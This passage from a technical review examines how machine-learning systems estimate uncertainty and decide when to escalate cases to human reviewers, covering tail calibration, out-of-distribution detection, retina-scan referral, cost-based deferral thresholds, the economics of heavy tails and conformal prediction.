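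The logistic version scored about 1 percent better on CRPS, the standard score, despite having the worse tail. Its tail was too light, and it clearly failed the tests of both conditions at 10 and 15 millimetres. The extreme value version did much better on these tests. At 15 millimetres it passed the severity test easily (p = 0.83) and narrowly failed the occurrence test (p = 0.04), though it failed the severity test at 5 and 10 millimetres. The tests assume independent cases, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations under the same storm, but this is still one of the few direct comparisons of tail shapes on real data.

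Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, asked whether more flexible models would solve the problem. They forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, and treated anything above 12.5 metres per second, the top 2.5 percent, as extreme. They compared three kinds of model, all trained with the CRPS:

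- a linear model that outputs the centre and width of a normal distribution cut off at zero
- a neural network that outputs the same two numbers
- a generative network that assumes no fixed shape and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each case.

None of the three models was reliably calibrated in the tail. The linear model looked well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. The researchers trained each network 100 times from different random starts. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated in the tail. The 100 ordinary networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but above 12.5 metres per second some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly wrong, so choosing one by its test score would in effect mean choosing its tail at random.

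Wessel and colleagues then changed the training loss. One loss added a penalty for tail miscalibration, and another gave extra weight to the part of the CRPS above the threshold. The table shows how results on later data differed from those of ordinary training, at one setting of the penalty's strength. The network figures are averages over 100 versions.

| Model | Addition to the loss | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
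|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.77% worse |
| Linear | Weighted score | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.09% worse |
| Network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.12% worse |
| Network | Weighted score | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.11% worse |
| Generative | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 0.98% worse |
| Generative | Weighted score | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.15% worse |

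The 187 percent increase is from a small error, and in absolute terms it is smaller than the linear model's improvement in the tail. The weighted score seems the better choice, since it roughly halved the tail error in all three models and barely worsened the CRPS. Both additions also made the 100 versions of each network more alike in the tail.

The study doesn't show that training can correct the shape of a tail. Two of the three models could only output a truncated normal distribution, so training could improve their forecasts of strong winds only by changing the distribution's centre and width. The threshold for strong winds was also moderate, exceeded in about one case in 40, because there were too few stronger winds to study. A system meant to catch one case in 10,000 would have to extrapolate from there.

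### When the errors are heavy-tailed

Many machine-learning studies check their uncertainty estimates more simply, by comparing squared errors with predicted variances. One statistic compares the average squared error with the average predicted variance. Another is the average of each squared error divided by its predicted variance, which should be 1. Both follow from the same assumption, so they should agree.

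Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, applied both statistics to nine published data sets of predicted chemical and physical properties and got opposite results on five of them. Pernot then simulated data sets of 5,000 cases in which the uncertainties were correct by construction, so a sound test would reject about 5 percent of the data sets. When the predicted variances had a very heavy tail, tests using the first statistic rejected more than 20 percent, while tests using the second rejected about 5 percent. When the errors divided by their predicted standard deviations followed a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, both rejected more than 30 percent.

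An average of squares depends heavily on its few largest terms. For a Student-t with ν of 4 or less, the squared error has infinite variance, so even an average over thousands of cases may be inaccurate, and the usual resampling methods underestimate how inaccurate it is. Grouping the cases by predicted uncertainty doesn't fix this, because the errors within a group can still be heavy-tailed. Pernot prefers the second statistic but concludes that neither is safe when errors have heavy tails, and recommends using prediction intervals or full distributions instead. An engineer who validates a heavy-tailed model with these statistics could reject a good model or accept a bad one because of a handful of cases.

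### Judging forecasts by the disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why asking which forecasts had warned of an unexpected flood is a bad way to judge them. In its simulation, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a third of the variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, and the long-run forecaster always issues the overall distribution. A third, which the paper calls the extremist, adds 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time. The table gives their average scores over 10,000 cases, where lower is better.

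| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% of outcomes | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. If only outcomes above some level count, the best strategy is to put all the probability above that level, since false alarms are not penalized. The perfect forecaster appears to predict too low. When the outcome reached 3, its central forecast was only 1 on average, because most of such an outcome was unpredictable bad luck. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in retail, where a shop sells out of strawberries by midday and managers then ask whether the forecast had predicted it.

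Forecasters can face serious consequences. Lerch and colleagues recall the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. A higher court later acquitted the scientists.

A team that retunes its escalation system after each missed disaster, and looks only at the disasters, faces the same incentive. It would end up with a model that forecasts extremes everywhere and sends reviewers more cases than they can handle. Wessel and colleagues saw a version of this in training. When they penalised only the severity part of tail miscalibration, which uses only outcomes above the threshold, the predicted sizes of extreme winds looked better calibrated, but every other measure got much worse.

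One remedy is to weight levels instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts errors only in the probabilities of passing high levels, but it does so on every day, including quiet ones. In the simulation, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, it gave 0.018 to the perfect forecaster, 0.019 to the long-run one and 0.575 to the extremist. This ranks the three correctly again, although the first two are now hard to tell apart. The weighting also adds no information. When Lerch and colleagues tested whether scores could distinguish a true normal distribution from a Student-t with ν = 5, the ordinary logarithmic score did better than the weighted scores at the most extreme thresholds.

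Another remedy is to group cases by what the model forecast. Overtopping should have occurred on about one in a hundred of the days to which the model gave a 1 percent chance of it. This comparison is fair because the grouping uses only forecasts issued in advance. But it requires the team to record outcomes for the cases the system did not escalate as well as those it did.

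## How well uncertainty signals detect unfamiliar inputs

An escalation score doesn't need a well-calibrated tail if it is reliably higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Researchers have tested many uncertainty scores for this, mostly on image classifiers, whose labels are categories and so have no tail. Most scores detect inputs that are very different from the training data more easily than those that differ subtly. Even a score that detects unfamiliar inputs well can select the wrong cases for review, because a model may be right on an unfamiliar input and wrong on a familiar one.

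### Two rates and the area under a curve

For a given threshold on an uncertainty score, the detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that score above it, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, familiar inputs tend to get the higher scores.

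The area under the ROC curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a system with few reviewers can use only the strictest ones, which flag the fewest inputs. The table shows the detection rate at three false alarm rates, assuming that scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with the same spread and that unfamiliar inputs score higher on average.

| Area under the curve | 5% false alarms | 1% | 0.1% |
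|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.675 | 16% | 5% | 0.7% |

An area of 0.90 sounds good, but a system that tolerates one false alarm per thousand familiar inputs would then miss nine in ten unfamiliar ones. (How many of its alarms are genuine also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.)

Many papers also report FPR95, which fixes one of the rates at 95 percent, but they differ on which one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass, and count how many unfamiliar inputs also pass. The SPADE results given earlier are instead false alarm rates, measured with the detection rate fixed at 95 percent.

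All these numbers depend on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose. Researchers call inputs "far" if they are very different from the training data and "near" if they are similar to it. For a classifier of cats and dogs, an airplane is far and a fox is near. Far inputs are easier to detect, so a test with only far inputs overstates how well a detector works. In the bicycle-rental test described earlier, for example, wildly wrong values were much easier to detect than an unseen season.

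The training data matter too. *Catalyst* (2026) tested a score based on the entropy of a network's internal channels. The score clearly beat a standard one on CIFAR, a collection of tiny photographs, but did slightly worse on larger and more complex data, with an FPR95 of 53 percent compared with 51 percent for the standard score.

### Tail shape against other scores

Few studies directly compare tail shape with variance, entropy or distance as escalation scores. Such comparisons are difficult partly because variance depends on tail weight as well as width. If ν falls from 100 to 5 at a fixed scale of 1, the variance of a Student-t rises from 1.02 to 1.67. Kurtosis, a common measure of tail weight, doesn't depend on width. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the kurtosis of a Student-t as 3 + 6/(ν − 4), which rises from 3.06 to 9 over the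 same range. But kurtosis is infinite once ν falls to 4, so it can't rank the heaviest tails.

A fair test has to change the tail and hold the variance fixed. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) did this for a different task, identifying which source generated an image. Its method fits Student-t distributions to each known source's typical responses. The researchers varied ν from 5, the heaviest tail, to 100, rescaling the distributions to keep the covariance the same. Average precision, a ranking measure on which 1 is perfect, fell gradually from 0.862 at ν = 5 to 0.848 at ν = 100. A heavy tail therefore helped a little, but each run used one ν for every image, so the result can't show whether the images with heavier tails are the unfamiliar ones.

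A fairly simple experiment would settle whether ν helps detect unfamiliar inputs beyond what predicted variance already shows. A model would output ν for each input, and researchers would match familiar and unfamiliar inputs by predicted variance, then check whether ν still separates them. The results in the rest of this section use other scores, so they support escalation based on uncertainty in general but don't show whether tail heaviness helps.

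Most of those scores come from a classifier's probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines the two simplest, which are the highest probability given to any label and the entropy, −Σ p log p. The probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.82. With only two labels, the two scores always rank inputs in the same order.

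### Certainty far from the data

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that these scores stop responding to distance in a common kind of network. The proof covers classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its raw outputs are exactly linear:

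f(x) = Vx + a

If one feature of the input increases without limit, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each class's raw output changes at a constant rate. The softmax function turns raw outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them, so if the rates differ, one class's probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose a network classifies an input x into one of two classes, and the gap between their raw outputs is 0.5x. The favoured class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5x)), which is 0.73 at x = 2, 0.993 at x = 10 and 0.999999998 at x = 40. If the training data ended at x = 2, the network's confidence would keep rising as inputs moved further beyond that data.

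An ensemble fails less severely, but it doesn't solve the problem. If three of five members converge on class A and two on class B, the average probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however far the input moves from the training data. That split would probably trigger a review, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that members disagree on such inputs. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the maximum probability, the entropy, the variance between members and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty all converge to fixed values, which may indicate high or low uncertainty.

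They illustrated this on two crescent-shaped clouds of points, similar to the data Wang and Aitchison used. For a single network, dropout and a standard ensemble, uncertainty was constant across large open areas. The effect was weaker in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

The theorem assumes that every raw output depends on every feature in the final region, but this assumption failed for about 6 percent of the points in one of the paper's plots. The theorem describes what happens as a numerical feature becomes extreme, so it doesn't cover small changes or categories such as blood type. The paper leaves open whether the theorem extends to GELU units, which many language models use.

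Whether an evidential network with ReLU layers predicts a heavy tail far from its training data is partly luck. The network sets α = 1 + log(1 + eᶻ), where z is linear in the input once the input is far enough from the data. If z rises with distance, the degrees of freedom ν grow without limit and the forecast approaches a normal distribution. If z falls, ν drops toward its minimum of 2, which gives a heavy tail. There are no training points in that region to determine whether z rises or falls.

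### A dog among the cats

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection, which also applies to inputs close to the training data. They argue that a detector should estimate whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Distance scores measure whether the network's internal features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the network is unsure which familiar label to assign. Both scores can stay the same when the source changes.

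In one experiment, researchers trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far its features lie from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the data. The score separated dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.537. The network had learned features that distinguish cats from vehicles, but dogs share those features, and its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats.

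Better distance measures can't fully fix this. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still couldn't completely separate the harder sets. Even the features of the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, left an error of more than 5 percent. Choosing only the most relevant features raised the area by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image were worse for others.

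Confidence scores can be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Some familiar photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the area under the curve was only about 0.6. Unfamiliar pictures of striped textures got the same uncertainty as familiar images. Across 14 image models, confidence scores missed an average of more than 60 percent of unfamiliar inputs at a threshold that flagged 5 percent of familiar ones.

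More training data can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. Li and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty for a network that sorted airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a distribution over the weights of its last layer. As they added familiar data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse. Similarly, in Young's example, a million more cases of type A gave the model no information about type B. The narrowing is correct for the weights, but it makes the uncertainty score less informative about new kinds of input.

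An escalation signal arguably doesn't need to flag unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, because the reviewer needs to see the model's mistakes. Li and colleagues partly agree, arguing that many applications should aim to cope with mild changes, such as images from another hospital, instead of flagging them. But when an object fits none of the labels, every answer is wrong, and their experiments show that the scores miss these cases.

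### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that teaching a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in altered images. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) shows a similar trade-off. One method trained on outliers reduced FPR95 from 42.0 to 6.6 percent, while the average error on corrupted images rose from 48.0 to 52.4 percent. An escalation system trained this way would miss fewer unfamiliar inputs but make more mistakes on cases the model might have handled.

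Adding an "unknown" label works only if the training examples for that label resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. It then correctly labelled bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

A third approach estimates the density of familiar inputs and flags any input where that density is low. A more accurate density can make a worse detector. In Li and colleagues' simplest example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same distribution centred on 2. The exact density is the same at −2 and 2, and using it to flag inputs gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.855. Flagging large positive values gives 0.921, but choosing that rule requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs are on.

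Ulmer and Cinà suggest several other directions, including distance-aware models, whose confidence falls as an input moves away from the training data. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, describes a recent version for classifiers built on language models. It replaces the softmax with

probability of class i ∝ (2 + q)^(d · zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the raw output for class i. The count q is how many of the nearest training examples in a row share the predicted label and were classified correctly. The number d runs from 1 for an input close to the training data to 0 for one farther away than any labelled example. With two classes, a gap of 3 in their raw outputs and q = 98, the favoured class has a probability of 0.999999 at d = 1, 0.80 at d = 0.1 and 0.5 at d = 0. However large the gap becomes, certainty vanishes at d = 0, which is what an ordinary softmax can't do.

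Schmaltz trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on social media posts, accepting a prediction only if its estimated probability was at least 0.95. The table shows the share accepted and the accuracy on those posts for two underlying language models. The full new method adds a further reliability check. The Bayesian method keeps a distribution over the weights of the last layer.

| Method | Phi-3.5: accepted | Accuracy | Mixtral: accepted | Accuracy |
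|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 96% | 0.78 | 99% | 0.68 |
| Bayesian last layer | 7% | 0.94 | 12% | 0.96 |
| Distance-aware method | 1% | 1.00 | 2% | 0.95 |

The distance-aware method avoided the ordinary softmax's severe overconfidence, but it would send 98 or 99 percent of the posts to people. With Mixtral, the Bayesian method accepted six times as many posts at about the same accuracy. On new film reviews, the distance-aware method accepted 68 and 74 percent with 99 percent accuracy. It is therefore good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at finding the easy cases among them. If all of a deployment's inputs shifted at once, it would send nearly everything to the reviewers.

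### Nineteen estimators compared

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 uncertainty methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 18 of them on ImageNet. To test detection, they mixed ordinary photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones. The corruptions, such as noise or blur, were strong enough to reduce accuracy by 27 percent.

A Mahalanobis method did best, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and it lost its advantage at the next level up. DDU, a distance-aware method based on a similar idea, did worst, with an area of 0.675. These results suggest that each distance-aware method has to be tested on the specific change that matters.

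Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The standard formula takes a set of predictions, such as those of an ensemble, and treats their average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In all 12 methods that allow this split, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet, so they ranked the images similarly. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

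Combining two separate methods worked better. The Mahalanobis score was nearly unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, and its correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. An engineer could use such a pair to escalate inputs the model is ignorant about but not inputs that are merely noisy. However, the networks had all trained fully on a large data set, and the methods may separate ignorance from noise differently when data are scarce. Mucsányi and colleagues point to a follow-up by de Jong and colleagues that examines this by removing training data.

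The most important result for escalation may be that performance on the different tasks was weakly related. Across methods, the correlation between detecting corrupted images and predicting the network's own mistakes was −0.25, so a score chosen because it detects unfamiliar inputs could be slightly worse at finding errors.

Predicting mistakes was also the more robust ability. As the corruption grew, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25 percent, but nearly all the methods still assigned wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones about as reliably as before. On the smaller CIFAR-10, the ability to predict mistakes declined along with accuracy. The ranking of methods also differed substantially between the two data sets on nine of thirteen tasks, so results on a small benchmark are a poor guide to how methods will compare in a large deployment.

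### Referring retina scans

The study that comes closest to testing detection and referral together concerns diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, trained networks to detect sight-threatening disease in scans. They ranked new scans by entropy, set aside the most uncertain ones for a medical expert, and measured performance on the rest. No doctors took part, so the study tests which cases a system would refer but not what happens after referral.

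In one experiment, a network was trained on 35,126 American scans and tested on 2,929 much noisier scans from India, taken with different equipment. The table gives the area under the curve, in percent, for the scans the network kept. This measures how well the network ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, so it should rise as uncertain scans are removed.

| Method | Scans | None referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
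|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | US | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| Dropout | India | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Single network | India | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Ensemble | India | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Variational ensemble | India | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Every method in the table diagnosed the Indian scans well without referral, but for most methods, referral made the remaining diagnoses worse. The exception was an ensemble of networks that each learn a simple distribution over their weights. A hospital that tested only the diagnoses without referral would have expected the whole system to work on these scans, whichever method it used.

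The results are less dramatic when measured by accuracy. With dropout, referring half the American scans to experts cut the error rate on the remaining scans from 9.1 to 2.6 percent, implying an error rate of 15.6 percent on the referred half. On the Indian scans, the error rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.9 percent, implying 14.5 percent on the referred half. The experts would have had the same workload, but the Indian scans they received would have been chosen little better than at random.

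The entropy score didn't detect the change of country either. Across the 12 methods, the area under the ROC curve for separating Indian from American scans ranged from 37 to 52 percent, where 50 percent is chance, and most networks were more certain about the noisier Indian scans. Both the diagnoses and the uncertainty estimates improved when the researchers used some Indian scans to choose training settings, without training on them.

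In the second experiment, the networks were trained on scans showing at most moderate disease, and severe cases appeared only in the test set. Every eye in that test set was diseased, so each error missed a case of disease.

| Method | Detection of severe scans (area, %) | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial ensemble | 79.7 | 54.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
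| Ensemble | 56.8 | 74.5 | 89.8 | 97.0 |
| Single network | 44.0 | 74.4 | 93.2 | 98.6 |
| Dropout | 34.9 | 86.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

The radial ensemble, which uses another way of learning distributions over weights, was the best at detecting severe scans but the worst at referral. It was uncertain about severe scans in general, but this barely helped to find the ones it had misclassified. Its accuracy also varied a lot between runs. Dropout was the worst detector because it was usually confident about severe scans. It was also usually right about them, probably because severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease. Its few errors were among its least certain cases, and it performed best at referral.

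Some of the other methods, including the single network, were confident about many of the patients they missed, so any threshold that spared reviewers most of the work would fail to flag those patients.

### Deferral when the data shift

Even a confidence score that ranks cases well doesn't measure how well the second decision-maker would do. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied small image classifiers that pass difficult cases to larger ones in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*. The ideal rule compares the two models' chances of being right, while the usual rule uses only the first model's confidence. The two rules rank cases identically if the second model is equally reliable on every case.

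A shift in the data can break that condition. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both models on 100 classes of photographs, some with 500 images each and the others with 50, then tested them on equal numbers of every class. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one on the rare classes. As the number of rare classes increased, deferral based on confidence fell further behind a rule trained to predict when the larger model would be right and the smaller one wrong. When all classes had the same number of training images, the trained rule had little or no advantage.

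The shift here changed only how common each class was, and the researchers left unfamiliar inputs to future work. Their second model was also a network. A person might do much better than a network on a strange case, or just as badly, and the first model's confidence doesn't show which. Learning this requires past cases that include the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct outcome, and such cases are scarcest for unfamiliar inputs. The learned rule also failed in one test, where the second model specialised in dogs but had seen some other images. The rule fitted its training cases closely but did not work on new ones.

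## Deciding when to hand over: costs, thresholds and base rates

Handing over a case pays only if the person's decision is likely to improve on the model's by more than the review costs. The system should therefore escalate when

expected loss if the model acts > cost of review + expected loss if the person decides

The oldest simplification treats the review as a fixed cost and ignores the person's mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a version for language-model agents. If a wrong action costs c_w, a review costs c_r and the model is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) · c_w on average. The cheapest policy is then to escalate when

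p < 1 − c_r/c_w

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the system should escalate below 75 percent confidence. If it costs a thousand times as much, the threshold is 99.9 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also show that a constant bias in the model's confidence estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. Overstating confidence by a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters at a threshold of 75 percent, but at 99.9 percent it lets the model act when its chance of error is twice what the costs justify.

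For the river, the relevant probability is the chance of overtopping. Suppose an overtopping without warning costs $10 million, a review costs $2,000, and a hydrologist's warning would prevent 80 percent of the loss. Review pays when

p · 10,000,000 > 2,000 + p · 2,000,000

or when p exceeds 0.00025. Of the earlier forecasts, the Student-t (0.00095) therefore goes to the hydrologist, and the normal with the same standard deviation doesn't. The normal with twice that standard deviation (0.00135) also goes, although a threshold on the tail index would miss it.

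An exceedance probability is enough when the harm is about the same however far the river rises above the levee. If damage grows with depth, the right score is the expected loss. For a loss ℓ(y) that starts from zero at level a and rises smoothly, this is

expected loss = ∫ ℓ′(y) · P(Y > y) dy, from a upwards

This is a weighted sum of exceedance probabilities, where the weight at each level is the extra damage from a slightly higher peak.

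### When the expected loss is infinite

The integral is finite only if the probabilities fall fast enough to offset the growing damage. Under a Student-t, P(Y > y) falls like y^(−ν), so a loss that grows like y^m has a finite expectation only when m is less than ν. Quadratic loss therefore has an infinite expectation when ν is 2 or less. Exponential loss grows faster than any power, so its expectation is infinite at any finite ν, even at ν = 100, where the forecast is almost indistinguishable from a normal one. When the expected loss is infinite, the cost rule would escalate every case. If the person's decision also leaves some chance of unlimited loss, both sides of the rule are infinite and can't be meaningfully compared.

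Economists encountered this problem before machine-learning researchers did. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, studied a standard utility function with constant relative risk aversion, under which a given percentage loss of consumption hurts more the poorer people already are. As Nordhaus (2010) summarises the result in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, expected utility is finite if the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known mean and variance. If people must estimate both from data, their forecast is a Student-t distribution, and expected utility is generally minus infinity. Geweke uses the word "fragile" to describe this dependence on the distribution and prior information.

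*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) builds a theorem about catastrophes on this example. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage. An extra unit of consumption is worth e^(−ηY), where η measures risk aversion, so it is worth most in the worst futures. If Y is normal with a known scale, the average of this value is finite. But if people learn the scale from n observations, Y follows a Student-t distribution and the average is infinite, however large n is.

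To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on V, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. With η = 2, it is 1/(1 + V) of present consumption, or about 1 percent if V is 100 and 0.1 percent if V is 1,000. Under the "dismal theorem", the average value of the extra unit grows without limit as V grows, no matter how much data is available. The analysis can therefore depend mainly on V, which nobody knows even roughly.

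Critics objected that the conclusion follows from an implausible loss function. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many kinds of uncertainty. Nordhaus's later paper considers an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard utility function, people should pay that sum no matter how small the chance of impact. *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy* points out that infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory, so theorists must either exclude such heavy tails or put bounds on utility.

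A bound removes the infinity, but Weitzman replies that it leaves an arbitrarily large number that depends on the bound. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he adds that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same utility function. If that function produces absurd results in extreme cases, the model's results also depend on a doubtful choice.

The two economists agree that a heavy tail is not enough by itself to change policy much. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares how fast probabilities fall with how fast damage rises as warming increases. In one illustration, a power-law distribution puts the chance that doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by at least 10°C at 1.4 percent, while a normal distribution with the same median and the same chance of passing 4.5°C puts it below one in a million. But a common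 damage function sets the cost of 10°C at only 19 percent of world output, which is too mild for the heavy tail to make much difference to policy.

### A capped example

The two river forecasts with equal variance show how much a cap can matter. Suppose a peak at the expected level of 4.0 metres costs 1 unit, and each further standard deviation (0.25 metres) multiplies the cost by e (about 2.7). A peak at the top of the levee, six standard deviations above the expected level, then costs about 400 units.

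| Cap on the loss | River level at the cap | Expected loss, normal | Expected loss, Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.7 m | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 7.5 m | 1.6 | 107 |
| 1 billion | 9.2 m | 1.6 | 28,000 |

Whether the system should escalate depends on the cap under the Student-t forecast, but not under the normal one. If a review costs 50 units and would prevent the whole loss, the system using the Student-t should escalate with a cap of a million but not with a cap of 1,000. The river may never have come near 7.5 metres, so its records can't show which cap is right.

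Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policy choice, and that a tail that dominates the expected loss need not dominate the decision. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, their probability is irrelevant to how much people should spend on deflection. Similarly, an escalation system needs only the difference between the loss with a review and the loss without one. If sandbags and evacuation can save at most 1,000 units on any day, the expected saving under the Student-t forecast is at most 2.6 units, however high the cap on total damage.

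Designers can often estimate how much harm a reviewer could prevent more easily than they can estimate the size of the worst disaster, but not when the reviewer could prevent the entire catastrophe, for example by refusing to start an irreversible process. The designer can then adapt Nordhaus's test for building codes, which involves repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes and checking whether the best policy stops changing. If raising the cap on the assumed loss tenfold changes which cases go to reviewers, the decision depends on the cap, and someone should choose it openly.

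### Learning when to defer

The cost rule also requires an estimate of how well the person would do. Learning to defer gets one from past cases that include the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary labels. All the outputs are probabilities q that sum to one. For a training case with true label y and expert answer m, the loss is

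−log q(y) − [m = y] · log q(defer)

where the bracket is one if the expert was right and zero otherwise. Cases the expert got right therefore push up the "defer" output.

Let e(x) be the probability that the expert is right on input x. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs that minimise the loss are

q(label i) = P(label i | x) / (1 + e(x))

q(defer) = e(x) / (1 + e(x))

"Defer" is the largest output exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best label. If that label has a 70 percent chance of being right and the expert has a 90 percent chance, the label's output is 0.37 and the "defer" output is 0.47, so the system defers. This is the cost rule when all errors cost the same and review is free. Mozannar and Sontag show how to add a review cost.

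Their method trains the classifier and the hand-over rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert handles badly. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, but a straight line can separate the labels only in the smaller group. A linear classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably fails on both. Trained with the hand-over rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one. The benefit should be greatest when data or model capacity is limited.

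This approach needs examples of the cases the system must hand over. Mozannar and Sontag assume that training cases come from the same source as future ones. On cases very unlike the training cases, the "defer" output is as unreliable as the model's other outputs. Rare cases are also hard to learn from. If 100 cases in a million are dangerous, a training set of 50,000 contains about five, too few for the system to learn when an expert would do better.

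Expert answers are also expensive. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* reports that the standard methods it tested used 8,000 labels per expert on one image collection and 50,000 on another, while its own conformal method used 840 and 1,500. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead chose which expert, if any, to consult on each training case, and matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries. Both methods reduce the cost of ordinary training, but neither supplies the missing dangerous cases.

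### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, using only a calibration set of cases with known outcomes. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*. An engineer scores each of n calibration cases by how far the outcome exceeded the model's predicted upper limit, with a negative score if the outcome fell below it. To allow an error rate of α, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The engineer then adds that score to the model's upper limit for each new case to get a corrected limit.

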